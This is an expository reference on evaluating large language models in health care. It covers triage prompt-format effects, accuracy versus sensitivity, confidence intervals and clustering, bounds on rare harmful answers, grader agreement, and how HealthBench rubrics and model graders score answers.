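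An average across models can hide large changes in opposite directions. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used patient-style versions of the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes to test three small models that anyone can download. When the models answered in free text instead of having to choose a letter, Gemma 3 4B scored 17 points higher, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points lower, which could be due to chance. For the two Gemma models, nearly all the cases that changed from right to wrong moved by one level of urgency, so a change of format puts borderline patients most at risk.

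The layout of the options caused some of the smaller Gemma model's errors. When the team shuffled which letter stood for which advice, the model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost the same as with free text. The team could also detect emergencies from the models' internal activity equally well in both formats. This suggests that the format affects how the models choose an answer more than how they process the case.

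Changing the instructions can reverse the ranking of two models. In an additional experiment for the critique, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% and GPT-5.3 Instant 74% when both answered the patient-style messages in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then added a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four categories, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90% to Gemini's 67%. They ran the second version only once, on 60 vignettes, but random variation between runs would not normally produce a gap that large. A hospital that compares models should therefore test them with the instructions it intends to deploy.

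In the psychiatric study, the models' urgency ratings changed little when the same prompt was run three times, with agreement of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. The team had set the temperature to 0.2, which makes answers vary less, but users of consumer chatbots usually can't change that setting. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, near-deterministic settings made repeated answers agree more often, but the model still under-triaged warning signs.

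Rewording had almost no effect on average in the psychiatric study, either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the patients' messages, and when GPT-5.4 wrote new ones from the same cases, accuracy changed by 0.8 points. But both models were told to include every relevant fact, and the original messages had a median length of 564 words. The result is reassuring about paraphrase, but it provides little evidence about accuracy when a patient types two misspelled lines on a phone and leaves out the most important symptom.

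## What is measured and how many cases are needed

Researchers score models' answers in so many ways that their results are often impossible to compare. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and evaluation of generative large language models in electronic health record applications*, reviewed 196 studies that used models on real health records. They counted 22 evaluation metrics and another 35 that a program calculates from the text, mostly by comparing it with a reference text. Not all of the 22 measure quality. The list in the review's 2025 preprint includes five formulas for how easy a text is to read, and the Mann–Whitney U test, which only checks whether two groups of scores differ.

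A wider search found even less agreement on which metrics to use. Matsuoka and colleagues extracted 3,646 results from studies across health care and found 1,454 distinct types of metric, an average of fewer than three results per type.

Studies use "accuracy" for different quantities. Some report the percentage of correct answers, while others have graders rate accuracy from 1 to 5. When Matsuoka and colleagues converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1, the median accuracy was 0.72 for percentages and 0.85 for ratings. The rated models were not necessarily better. A score of 0.75 on an exam means that a quarter of the answers were wrong, but a rating of 0.75 could mean that every answer was broadly right but left out a minor point.

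### Comparing texts by their words

Text-similarity metrics are popular because they cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time. A developer can use them overnight to compare twenty versions of a program that summarizes patient records. ROUGE-1, for instance, counts the single words that two texts share.

Suppose a radiologist's report reads "There is no evidence of a fracture". If a model writes "There is evidence of a fracture", it matches six of the seven words but reports the opposite finding. "The bone is intact" would be correct, but it matches only one word.

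Only three of the 196 studies checked such metrics against human judgement. The preprint by Du and colleagues gives the results as Spearman coefficients, which are 1 when two measures rank the texts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For summaries of clinical text, the coefficients ranged from 0.075 to 0.24. For the conclusions of reports on PET scans, they ranged from 0.075 to 0.568, and the highest came from a metric adapted to such reports.

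The preprint's main text states that none of the metrics correlated with human evaluation, but its table contradicts this. The published abstract makes the more careful claim that none showed a strong correlation. A metric with a coefficient of 0.568 may be good enough for discarding the worst of many versions, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether a particular report is safe to send.

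### How 94% accuracy can be a bad result

Counting right and wrong answers avoids the problem of wording, but the count can still mislead when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose a model reads 1,000 invented cases, 50 of them emergencies.

| | Model says emergency | Model reassures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not an emergency | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

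Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%.

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the model flags, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The other 40% are under-triaged. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the model does not flag, here 910 out of 950, or about 96%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real emergencies, here 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

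A program that told every patient not to worry would be 95% accurate on these cases, one point more than the model, but would miss all 50 emergencies. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, use the same proportions to warn against relying on accuracy alone. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, when one kind of case is rare. The model scores 78% on that measure and the program scores 50%.

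Accuracy and positive predictive value also depend on the mix of cases. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were emergencies and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would fall from 94% to 78%, and the share of its alarms that were real would rise from 43% to 93%. Many researchers deliberately include plenty of emergencies, which is sensible for measuring sensitivity. But the share of false alarms in such a test is a poor guide to the share in a clinic where one patient in twenty has an emergency.

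Someone with chest pain cares most about sensitivity, while the manager of a crowded emergency department also worries about false alarms. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can reach 100% sensitivity by sending everyone to hospital. The table of counts is the most useful thing a paper can print, because readers can use it to calculate whichever measure they need.

Some models attach a probability to each diagnosis, which lets an evaluator check calibration with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the diagnosis was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If a model gives ten diagnoses a probability of 90% each and seven are right, its score is 0.25. With a probability of 70% each, its score would be 0.21. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, but only the second set of probabilities gives a doctor a fair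 idea of when to check the diagnosis.

An evaluation's conclusion can also depend on which part of a doctor's work it measures. In a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, described by HealthDay (2026), models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Measuring only the final diagnosis would have missed this weakness. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that announced the results, the team tested 21 models on 29 published cases and devised a score to prevent strong results in some areas from hiding weak results in others.

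The score treats performance in five domains as points on a radar chart and measures the area inside them. If the domains are evenly spaced, a model with 80% in every domain scores 0.64, and a model with 100% in four and 0% in the fifth scores 0.60, although both average 80%. So the score penalizes imbalance, but only slightly in this example. It also depends on the order of the domains around the chart. A model with 0% in two domains and 100% in the rest scores 0.40 if those two are adjacent and 0.20 if they are not. The five separate results are more useful to readers.

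### What a correct answer can cost

None of these measures include the harm a model can do even when its answer is correct. A model that names the right diagnosis but orders six needless tests scores as well as one that names the same diagnosis and orders no needless tests.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study, published in *NEJM AI* the same year, in which Dvir Aran and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and had each system write a plan of care. They then used Medicare rates to price the tests and referrals in those plans and in the plans of the doctors who had seen the patients.

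Plans from the 20 general-purpose models cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the $97 average for doctors' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The system with the cheapest plans averaged $209, more than twice the doctors' figure, and the one with the most expensive plans averaged $599. Plans from systems built for medicine were no cheaper.

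Tests accounted for about half of the difference and referrals to specialists for most of the rest. Doctors ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits. Stanford Health Policy says that every system recommended testing in those visits, but TechTarget reports more precisely that models added tests in 45% to 79% of them, depending on the system. The models often added the same routine blood tests, such as a blood count, a metabolic panel and a thyroid test.

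A needless blood test wastes money and can also harm the patient. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall within it. A comprehensive metabolic panel reports 14 values, and if these were independent, about half of all healthy patients would have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%). The real share is lower because the values are related, but some healthy people will still have further tests and weeks of worry.

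Some of the extra $217 is justified, however. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the doctor had left out. The doctors had also examined the patients and could see that some needed nothing, while the models had only the notes. The study priced recommendations, and a doctor using these systems would presumably reject many of them. It shows that the models tend to order more, but not how much a hospital's spending would rise.

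Instructions to be careful with money narrowed the gap but did not close it. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports research in which chatbots could recognize needless tests but had trouble where medical experts disagreed. The two findings are compatible, since a model may recognize a needless test when asked and still include it in its own plan.

An evaluator can report cost next to accuracy with little extra work. *MedAction* (2026) did so for 100 difficult cases in which models had to order tests before making a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3-mini diagnosed 62% of cases correctly, and the tests it ordered cost about $1,162 per case. A model that the researchers had trained for the task diagnosed 70% correctly, with tests costing about $1,011 per case. Before that training, the same model's tests cost the least, about $841 per case, but it diagnosed only 46% correctly.

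### How precise a score is

Every score comes from one set of cases, and a different set would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval shows how much the score could vary. If many teams repeated a study in the same way and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for a language model's score. If a model answers a share p of n independent cases correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p. A model that gets 45 of 50 cases right scores 90%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 98%.

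For the invented model above, accuracy is 94%, give or take 1.5 points. The sensitivity of 60% is much less certain, give or take 14 points, because it is calculated from only the 50 emergencies. A paper with 1,000 cases may therefore give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, the number that matters most.

Many evaluations give no interval. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations, says researchers have largely treated a model's score as an exact measurement.

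Intervals matter most when a paper ranks models. Suppose one model gets 45 of 50 cases right and another gets 40. The difference is 10 points, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, or 7.1 points. The interval for the difference runs from −4 to +24 points, so the second model could be slightly better than the first or much worse.

If both models answered the same 50 cases, the evaluator can learn more by comparing their scores case by case, because some cases are hard for every model and don't help to tell the two apart. Miller recommends this wherever possible. In one of his examples, with moderately correlated scores, it reduces the variance of the estimated difference between the models by a third, the same reduction that 50% more cases would give.

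Even with pairing, the difference between 45 and 40 is not statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the stronger model got five cases right that the weaker one got wrong, and never the reverse. If the models were equally good, each of those five cases would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16. That is 6.25%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the stronger model alone was right on eight cases and the weaker alone on three, the difference would be quite unsurprising even between equally good models.

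To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 90% and 80%, a team would need about 200 cases per model without pairing, or about 680 for 90% and 85%. With enough cases, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to calculate the number of cases needed before the study, starting from the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

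A team that compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, testing each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. With dozens of metrics to choose from, the only good protection is to name the main one in advance.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases. Miller's method assumes that the questions are a random draw from all the questions the evaluator cares about. That is roughly true when a team samples hospital records at random, but clearly not when two doctors invent 30 cases. If the cases are tidier than real ones or the reference answers are wrong, the interval can be narrow and still far from the model's true performance.

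### No harmful answers in 30 cases

The usual formula for the standard error is misleading when every answer in the sample is good. For 30 good answers out of 30, it gives zero, as if the model could never fail. At least a quarter of the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed had samples smaller than 30, so this problem comes up often.

A better method is to calculate how high the rate of harmful answers must be before seeing none would be unlikely. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 cases. A model that gives a harmful answer in almost one case in ten would therefore still have a 5% chance of giving none in 30 cases, and a model with a lower rate would have a higher chance.

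| Cases without a harmful answer | Highest rate still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples the limit is close to 3/n, so a team needs about 3,000 cases to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even at that rate, 230,000 of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would get a harmful answer.

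The invented paper from the start of this reference concluded that the chatbot is "safe" after finding no harmful answers in 30 cases. Its data could not rule out harmful answers for one in eleven patients. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* used seven questions and more reasonably calls its comparison of models exploratory. If a model gave no harmful answers to seven questions, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 35%.

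The table's figures also hold only if the graders would have noticed every harmful answer and the cases are of the relevant kind. To test for missed emergencies, the team needs 3,000 emergencies, which means reading 60,000 consecutive cases in a clinic where 5% of patients have one. Collecting emergencies on purpose takes far less work, but the test then no longer shows how often an alarm would be false in ordinary use.

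### Why 960 answers can be worth 113

These formulas treat every case as independent, but many studies use the same patient several times. The 960 responses in the test of ChatGPT Health came from 60 vignettes, each in 16 variations. If a model misjudges a patient once, it will probably do so again when only the patient's sex or insurance has changed, so later answers about the same patient add less information than the first.

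Statisticians call such a group of related answers a cluster. Suppose a cluster has m answers, each with variance v, and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances of rv each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. For independent answers it would be v/m. The whole set of n answers is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

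effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 960, m = 16 and an assumed correlation of r = 0.5, the effective sample is 960/8.5, or about 113. It would be 960 if the answers within a vignette were unrelated (r = 0), 384 if they were weakly correlated (r = 0.1), and 60 if they were always identical (r = 1). Careful researchers estimate r from their own data or use a method that allows for the correlation.

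Miller tested how much this matters using real models and general tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for clusters and 0.44 when he did not. Cutting the number of questions to about a ninth would be expected to increase the error by the same factor of three. On RACE-H, another reading test, allowing for clusters changed the standard error by only 10%.

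The effect is just as large for the best-known figure about ChatGPT Health, that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Treating the 64 emergency responses as independent gives an interval of 52% plus or minus 12 points. Applying Miller's formula to the counts for the four emergency vignettes widens it to plus or minus 37 points. Even that interval is too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two patients and the formula needs many clusters to be reliable.

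Clustering makes the estimate of how often the model fails overall less precise, but it makes comparisons among the 16 variations of a case more precise. The best way to find out whether a friend's remark changes the advice is to compare answers about the same patient with and without the remark, since everything else stays equal.

Repeated runs of an identical prompt also form a cluster. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. By contrast, doubling the number of questions halves the variance. A team that has run out of cases can therefore benefit from a few repeats, but dozens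 add little more.

Lowering the temperature setting is another way to reduce random variation, but researchers disagree about it. McKinney and colleagues suggest it, while Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In his example of a simple true-or-false test, lowering the temperature makes the model always right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. The answers stop varying, but the score is no more precise than one from a single run at the normal setting. The score can also shift. In another of his examples, it rises from 67% to 75% with no increase in the model's knowledge.

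Miller has the better argument about chatbots whose users can't change the temperature, but a hospital that will run its own software at temperature zero should test it at that setting.

### When a small study is enough

One clear failure is enough to show that a model can fail in that way. If a company says that its chatbot always sends people with signs of a stroke to hospital, a single conversation in which it tells such a person to rest refutes the claim. The researcher needs to choose a case on which doctors would agree, keep the full conversation, and record the date and the chatbot's version. One example doesn't show how often the failure happens, and the next update may remove it, but the company now knows what to look for.

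A small sample can be enough to detect a very large effect. In the critique of the ChatGPT Health study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice to one asthma patient reversed completely when the answer format changed, so 25 runs in each format were enough to show the effect.

Rejecting a bad model takes fewer cases than approving a good one. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of 20 independent cases, its true rate on such cases is almost certainly above 30%, and a clinic can stop testing. If it gives none in 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14%.

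## Who grades the answers, and against what standard

Even a large sample is useful only if the graders recognize harmful answers. In the invented paper at the start of this reference, two clinicians scored every answer from 1 to 5. They never wrote down what separates a 4 from a 5, and nobody else scored the same answers, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on those two people.

Evaluators grade answers in five main ways, and many studies combine them.

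| Method | What it captures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | Whether an expert would accept the answer, including faults that nobody listed in advance | Expert time for every answer | Each grader applies a private standard, and style affects the verdict |
| Five-point scale | Degrees of quality, often on several dimensions | Expert time for every answer and dimension | Graders differ on what a 3 means, and an average can conceal a few terrible answers |
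| Rubric | Whether the answer contains particular things that experts wanted or feared | Many hours to write the criteria, less to apply them | Graders miss errors that no criterion covers |
| Fixed reference answer | Whether the answer matches the accepted one | Almost nothing once the key exists | Defensible alternatives count as wrong, and the key may contain errors |
| Model grader | Whatever its instructions describe, for thousands of answers | Little per answer, plus human checks | Scores change with the choice of grader, which may favour answers like its own |

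An average rating can hide bad answers. Thirty answers average 4.5 out of 5 if half are rated 4 and half are rated 5, but also if 26 are rated 5, one is rated 2 and three are rated 1. A paper that uses a scale should therefore report how many answers received each rating and describe the worst ones.

### What 71 studies with human graders did

In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged how much they could trust a model's answers. Seventy of the studies included ChatGPT.

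In 51 studies (72%), clinicians from a single specialty did all the grading. At least 47 studies (66%) had five graders or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Using one specialty is sensible when the questions are technical, as when eye surgeons judge advice about eye surgery, but colleagues with the same training may share the same habits and overlook the same problems. Yang and colleagues also question whether clinicians should judge if an answer is understandable or empathetic, since patients are better placed to do so.

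The most common tools were five-point scales, used in 24 studies, and rubrics the researchers made themselves, used in 23. Others used scales with 3, 4, 6, 10 or 12 points. Only two studies relied solely on a validated instrument (a questionnaire that other researchers had already tested), although some combined one with another method.

Studies also used the same words for different things. Accuracy included factual correctness in 45 studies, agreement with clinical guidelines in 12, and being up to date in only 4. An answer that repeats an old guideline could score well on agreement with guidelines and badly on being up to date. "Usefulness" was even vaguer and meant relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study. Five studies gave no definitions.

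Only 18 of the 71 studies (25%) assessed safety. Of these, 12 checked whether an answer could cause harm, and the other 6 checked only whether it might confuse people or whether it included suitable warnings. So two papers can both report that a chatbot is safe when only one of them checked whether its answers could cause harm.

The review left out 105 reports that were mainly about selecting or improving models, and grading may differ in those reports. But the studies it kept are the ones patients and doctors are most likely to see quoted.

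### QUEST, an earlier attempt at a standard

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies for *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. They sorted the qualities that graders had rated into 17 dimensions under five principles: quality of information, understanding, expression, safety and trust. The initials of these principles give the framework its name, QUEST. The framework divides evaluation into three stages: planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review.

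QUEST helps teams notice what they might otherwise forget to grade, such as empathy, bias and harm, which are separate questions from accuracy. McKinney and colleagues point out that shared definitions also make it easier to combine results from different studies.

Tam and colleagues offer less help with the grading itself. They adapted most of their definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and for most dimensions they only list the rating scales that earlier studies used. Their definition of accuracy requires a response to be correct, precise and free of errors. A grader can learn from this what a perfect answer looks like, but not whether a slightly wrong dose deserves a 4 or a 1. Each team still has to decide this and write it down, preferably with an example answer for each rating.

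QUEST appeared in September 2024, too late for many of the studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues to use it. The many homemade rubrics in those studies therefore do not prove that researchers rejected QUEST.

### Why 84% agreement can be poor

Papers often report how frequently two graders agreed, but this can be misleading when almost all answers fall into one category. If two graders each picked 90 of 100 answers at random to call safe, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100 answers on average.

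| | Grader B: safe | Grader B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader A: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each of them called 10 answers unsafe, and they picked the same answer only twice.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

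κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

If two graders each labeled 90% of answers safe at random, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for an expected agreement of 82%. If their observed agreement is 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two graders provide very little evidence about which answers are unsafe.

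Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both graders had called 50 of the 100 answers safe and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Readers therefore need the table of counts as well as the kappa.

Graders who work from the same guidelines, as the three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study did, may make the same mistakes, so a high kappa does not show that graders are right. A study with a low kappa can still be useful, because disagreements about individual answers can cancel out over many answers. The doctors in the NYU comparison often disagreed on individual answers, but their ranking of general-purpose models above specialized tools was still informative.

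Correcting for chance agreement matters for model graders too. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports an audit of 21 model graders in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. If a paper reports 80% agreement between a model and a doctor, kappa may be about 0.4.

### Blinding, length and tone

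Blinding means hiding from the graders which model or person wrote each answer. Without it, a doctor who distrusts chatbots may grade their answers more harshly, and a researcher who built one may grade them more leniently. To blind graders properly, a team has to remove names and standard disclaimers, put all answers into the same layout and shuffle their order. It should also ask the graders afterwards to guess who wrote each answer, since a model's style can reveal its identity.

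In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that physicians had already answered online. Health professionals, who were not told which answer was which, preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 ratings. They rated 45% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52, so the graders could often have guessed the source. The study also doesn't show how much of the preference came from better medical content and how much from greater length and a warmer tone.

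Testing whether a grader rewards a feature such as length requires changing that feature while leaving the content alone. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this for length in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using general questions and model graders. They took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each rated the padded answer better in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). Today's graders are much stronger than the two that failed, so these rates don't estimate how often they would make the same mistake. But the experiment shows that a grader can reward length alone, and a team can run the same test on its own grader in an afternoon.

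A longer answer can also score higher on a rubric more legitimately, because it has more chances to mention what the criteria require, but a patient may still find it harder to use. HealthBench Professional, a newer version of OpenAI's HealthBench, therefore adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

OpenAI released the original HealthBench in May 2025, and it has become the best-known test of free-text medical answers. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians to develop its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Language models generated many of the conversations from situations that physicians considered important, and others came from physicians trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

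For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria describing what a good reply should include or avoid. The median conversation has 11. Most criteria apply to one conversation only, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which at least two physicians had to validate, recur in many. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The following rubric is invented, for a man who reports crushing chest pain:

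| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Suggests chewing an aspirin unless he is allergic | +6 |
| Asks whether he is short of breath | +4 |
| Says that the pain is probably muscular | −8 |

A model grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion in a separate request. It receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. A reply that mentions the ambulance and the aspirin earns 16 of 20 points, or 80%. If it also says that the pain is probably muscular, it earns 8 of 20, or 40%. The tested model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

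A physician who spent one minute on each decision would need more than 900 hours to grade a single model on 5,000 conversations with 11 criteria each.

### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI collected 60,896 decisions from 186 physicians to find out whether GPT-4.1 grades like a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that these decisions cover 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, and that exactly two physicians judged nearly every pair.

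The physicians decided that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time. A useless grader that marked every reply "met" would agree with them just as often, so OpenAI used a stricter measure called macro F1. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" decisions that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" decisions that the grader matched. The F1 for "not met" works the same way, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two. The useless grader would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of about 0.44.

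GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 combinations and got 0.707, so the result is reproducible.

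That is a modest standard, though, because the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Given how often they said "met", this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.37. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians who graded 911 items agreed somewhat more closely, with a kappa of 0.512. The scores resulting from their decisions still differed by an average of 0.235 per reply, where a perfect reply scores 1.

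Borgohain and Mariathas found that the disagreement had little to do with how strict individual physicians were, which accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation left out something they needed to know or was ambiguously worded (28.0% of cases) than when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%) or nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Evaluators can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing more complete cases, but most of it would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same reply twice, so some of the rest may come from physicians grading inconsistently.

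The check was also limited to the 34 consensus criteria. In the AI Overviews study, which used HealthBench's rubrics for 3,474 answers, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The macro F1 of 0.709 does not directly measure how well GPT-4.1 applies those criteria.

### Errors that no criterion covers

If the reply to the man with chest pain recommended a hundred times the correct dose of aspirin, it would still score 80%, because it mentions aspirin and the ambulance.

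Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one medical error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed drug interactions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

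The most common result was an identical score for both versions. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer beat the damaged one in 59.9% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, did barely better than chance. The original answer won most of the time for only 3 of the 13 types of error. Dosage errors, which reviewers readily agreed were serious, were among those the rubrics caught least often.

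Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs with two other models, and ties were again the most common result, so a weak grader does not explain the problem. A high rubric score is therefore poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. The experiment does not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors and nobody had verified that o3's original answers were error-free.

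Adding up points can also hide the omission of a critical step. In the invented rubric, a reply that suggests aspirin and asks about breathlessness but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 50%, the same as a reply that says only "call an ambulance". Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ismail and colleagues that suggests this matters in practice. On five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. Jiang and colleagues propose a cap, so that a reply that omits a critical step cannot get a good score by doing everything else well. This seems right for emergencies, if the physicians agree on which steps are critical.

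Other critics object to basing the criteria on physicians' opinions. Mutisya and colleagues, whom Borgohain and Mariathas cite, argue for using published clinical guidelines instead and recording which version was used. This would make disputes easier to settle and the rubric easier to update, although guidelines contain little about how to talk to a frightened patient.

### Later versions and their scores

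OpenAI reported scores for seven models on the original HealthBench, including 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. The same models scored between 0% and 31.6% on a subset of hard conversations, and between 82.6% and 92.8% on the subset of consensus criteria. A "HealthBench score" is therefore close to meaningless unless the version is named.

HealthBench Professional contains 525 tasks based on clinicians' own questions. According to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, OpenAI chose them from 15,079 candidates so that tasks difficult for its recent models were about 3.5 times as common as in a random sample. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Physicians in each task's specialty also wrote answers, with unlimited time and web access.

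| System | HealthBench Professional score, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

These scores come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, which does not cover models released after May 2026. They cannot be compared with the original HealthBench scores because the tasks, criteria and scoring differ.

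GPT-5.4's small lead over the physicians needs particular caution. Wizwand lists GPT-5.4 as the grader of the physicians' answers, so the model seems to have compared its own work with theirs. On the other hand, selecting tasks that were hard for OpenAI's models put those models at a disadvantage. The published scores don't show which effect was larger.

OpenAI has since applied the approach to mental health. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark made with more than 80 mental health experts. It covers more than emergencies, which most earlier tests focused on.

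### How much the choice of model grader matters

Changing the grader can change a score more than changing the model being tested. Ren and colleagues collected one small model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and graded them twice. The answers scored 0.247 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 0.420 with the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini. Random variation between runs was only about 0.015.

A lenient grader distorts a comparison less if it is equally lenient with every model. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the benchmark's usual grader did for all 11 models tested. Such a shift can leave the ranking unchanged, but it makes scores from papers with different graders impossible to compare. The ranking becomes less reliable when a grader favours some models, and McKinney and colleagues warn that models can strongly favour answers from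 their own family. This bias could affect the HealthBench results in the NYU comparison.

Some model graders agree with clinicians as well as clinicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, in which agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the difference to the models' greater consistency rather than better judgement. If two doctors often disagree, a grader that always takes the middle view will agree with each of them quite well without knowing more than either.

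The evidence suggests that one condition for placing some trust in a model grader is that the criteria are specific enough that it only has to look for a stated fact. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that weak and strong graders differed a lot when they applied a generic rubric, and much less when the criteria spelled out the facts. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that vague criteria cause trouble for people too, by leading raters back to their overall impressions.

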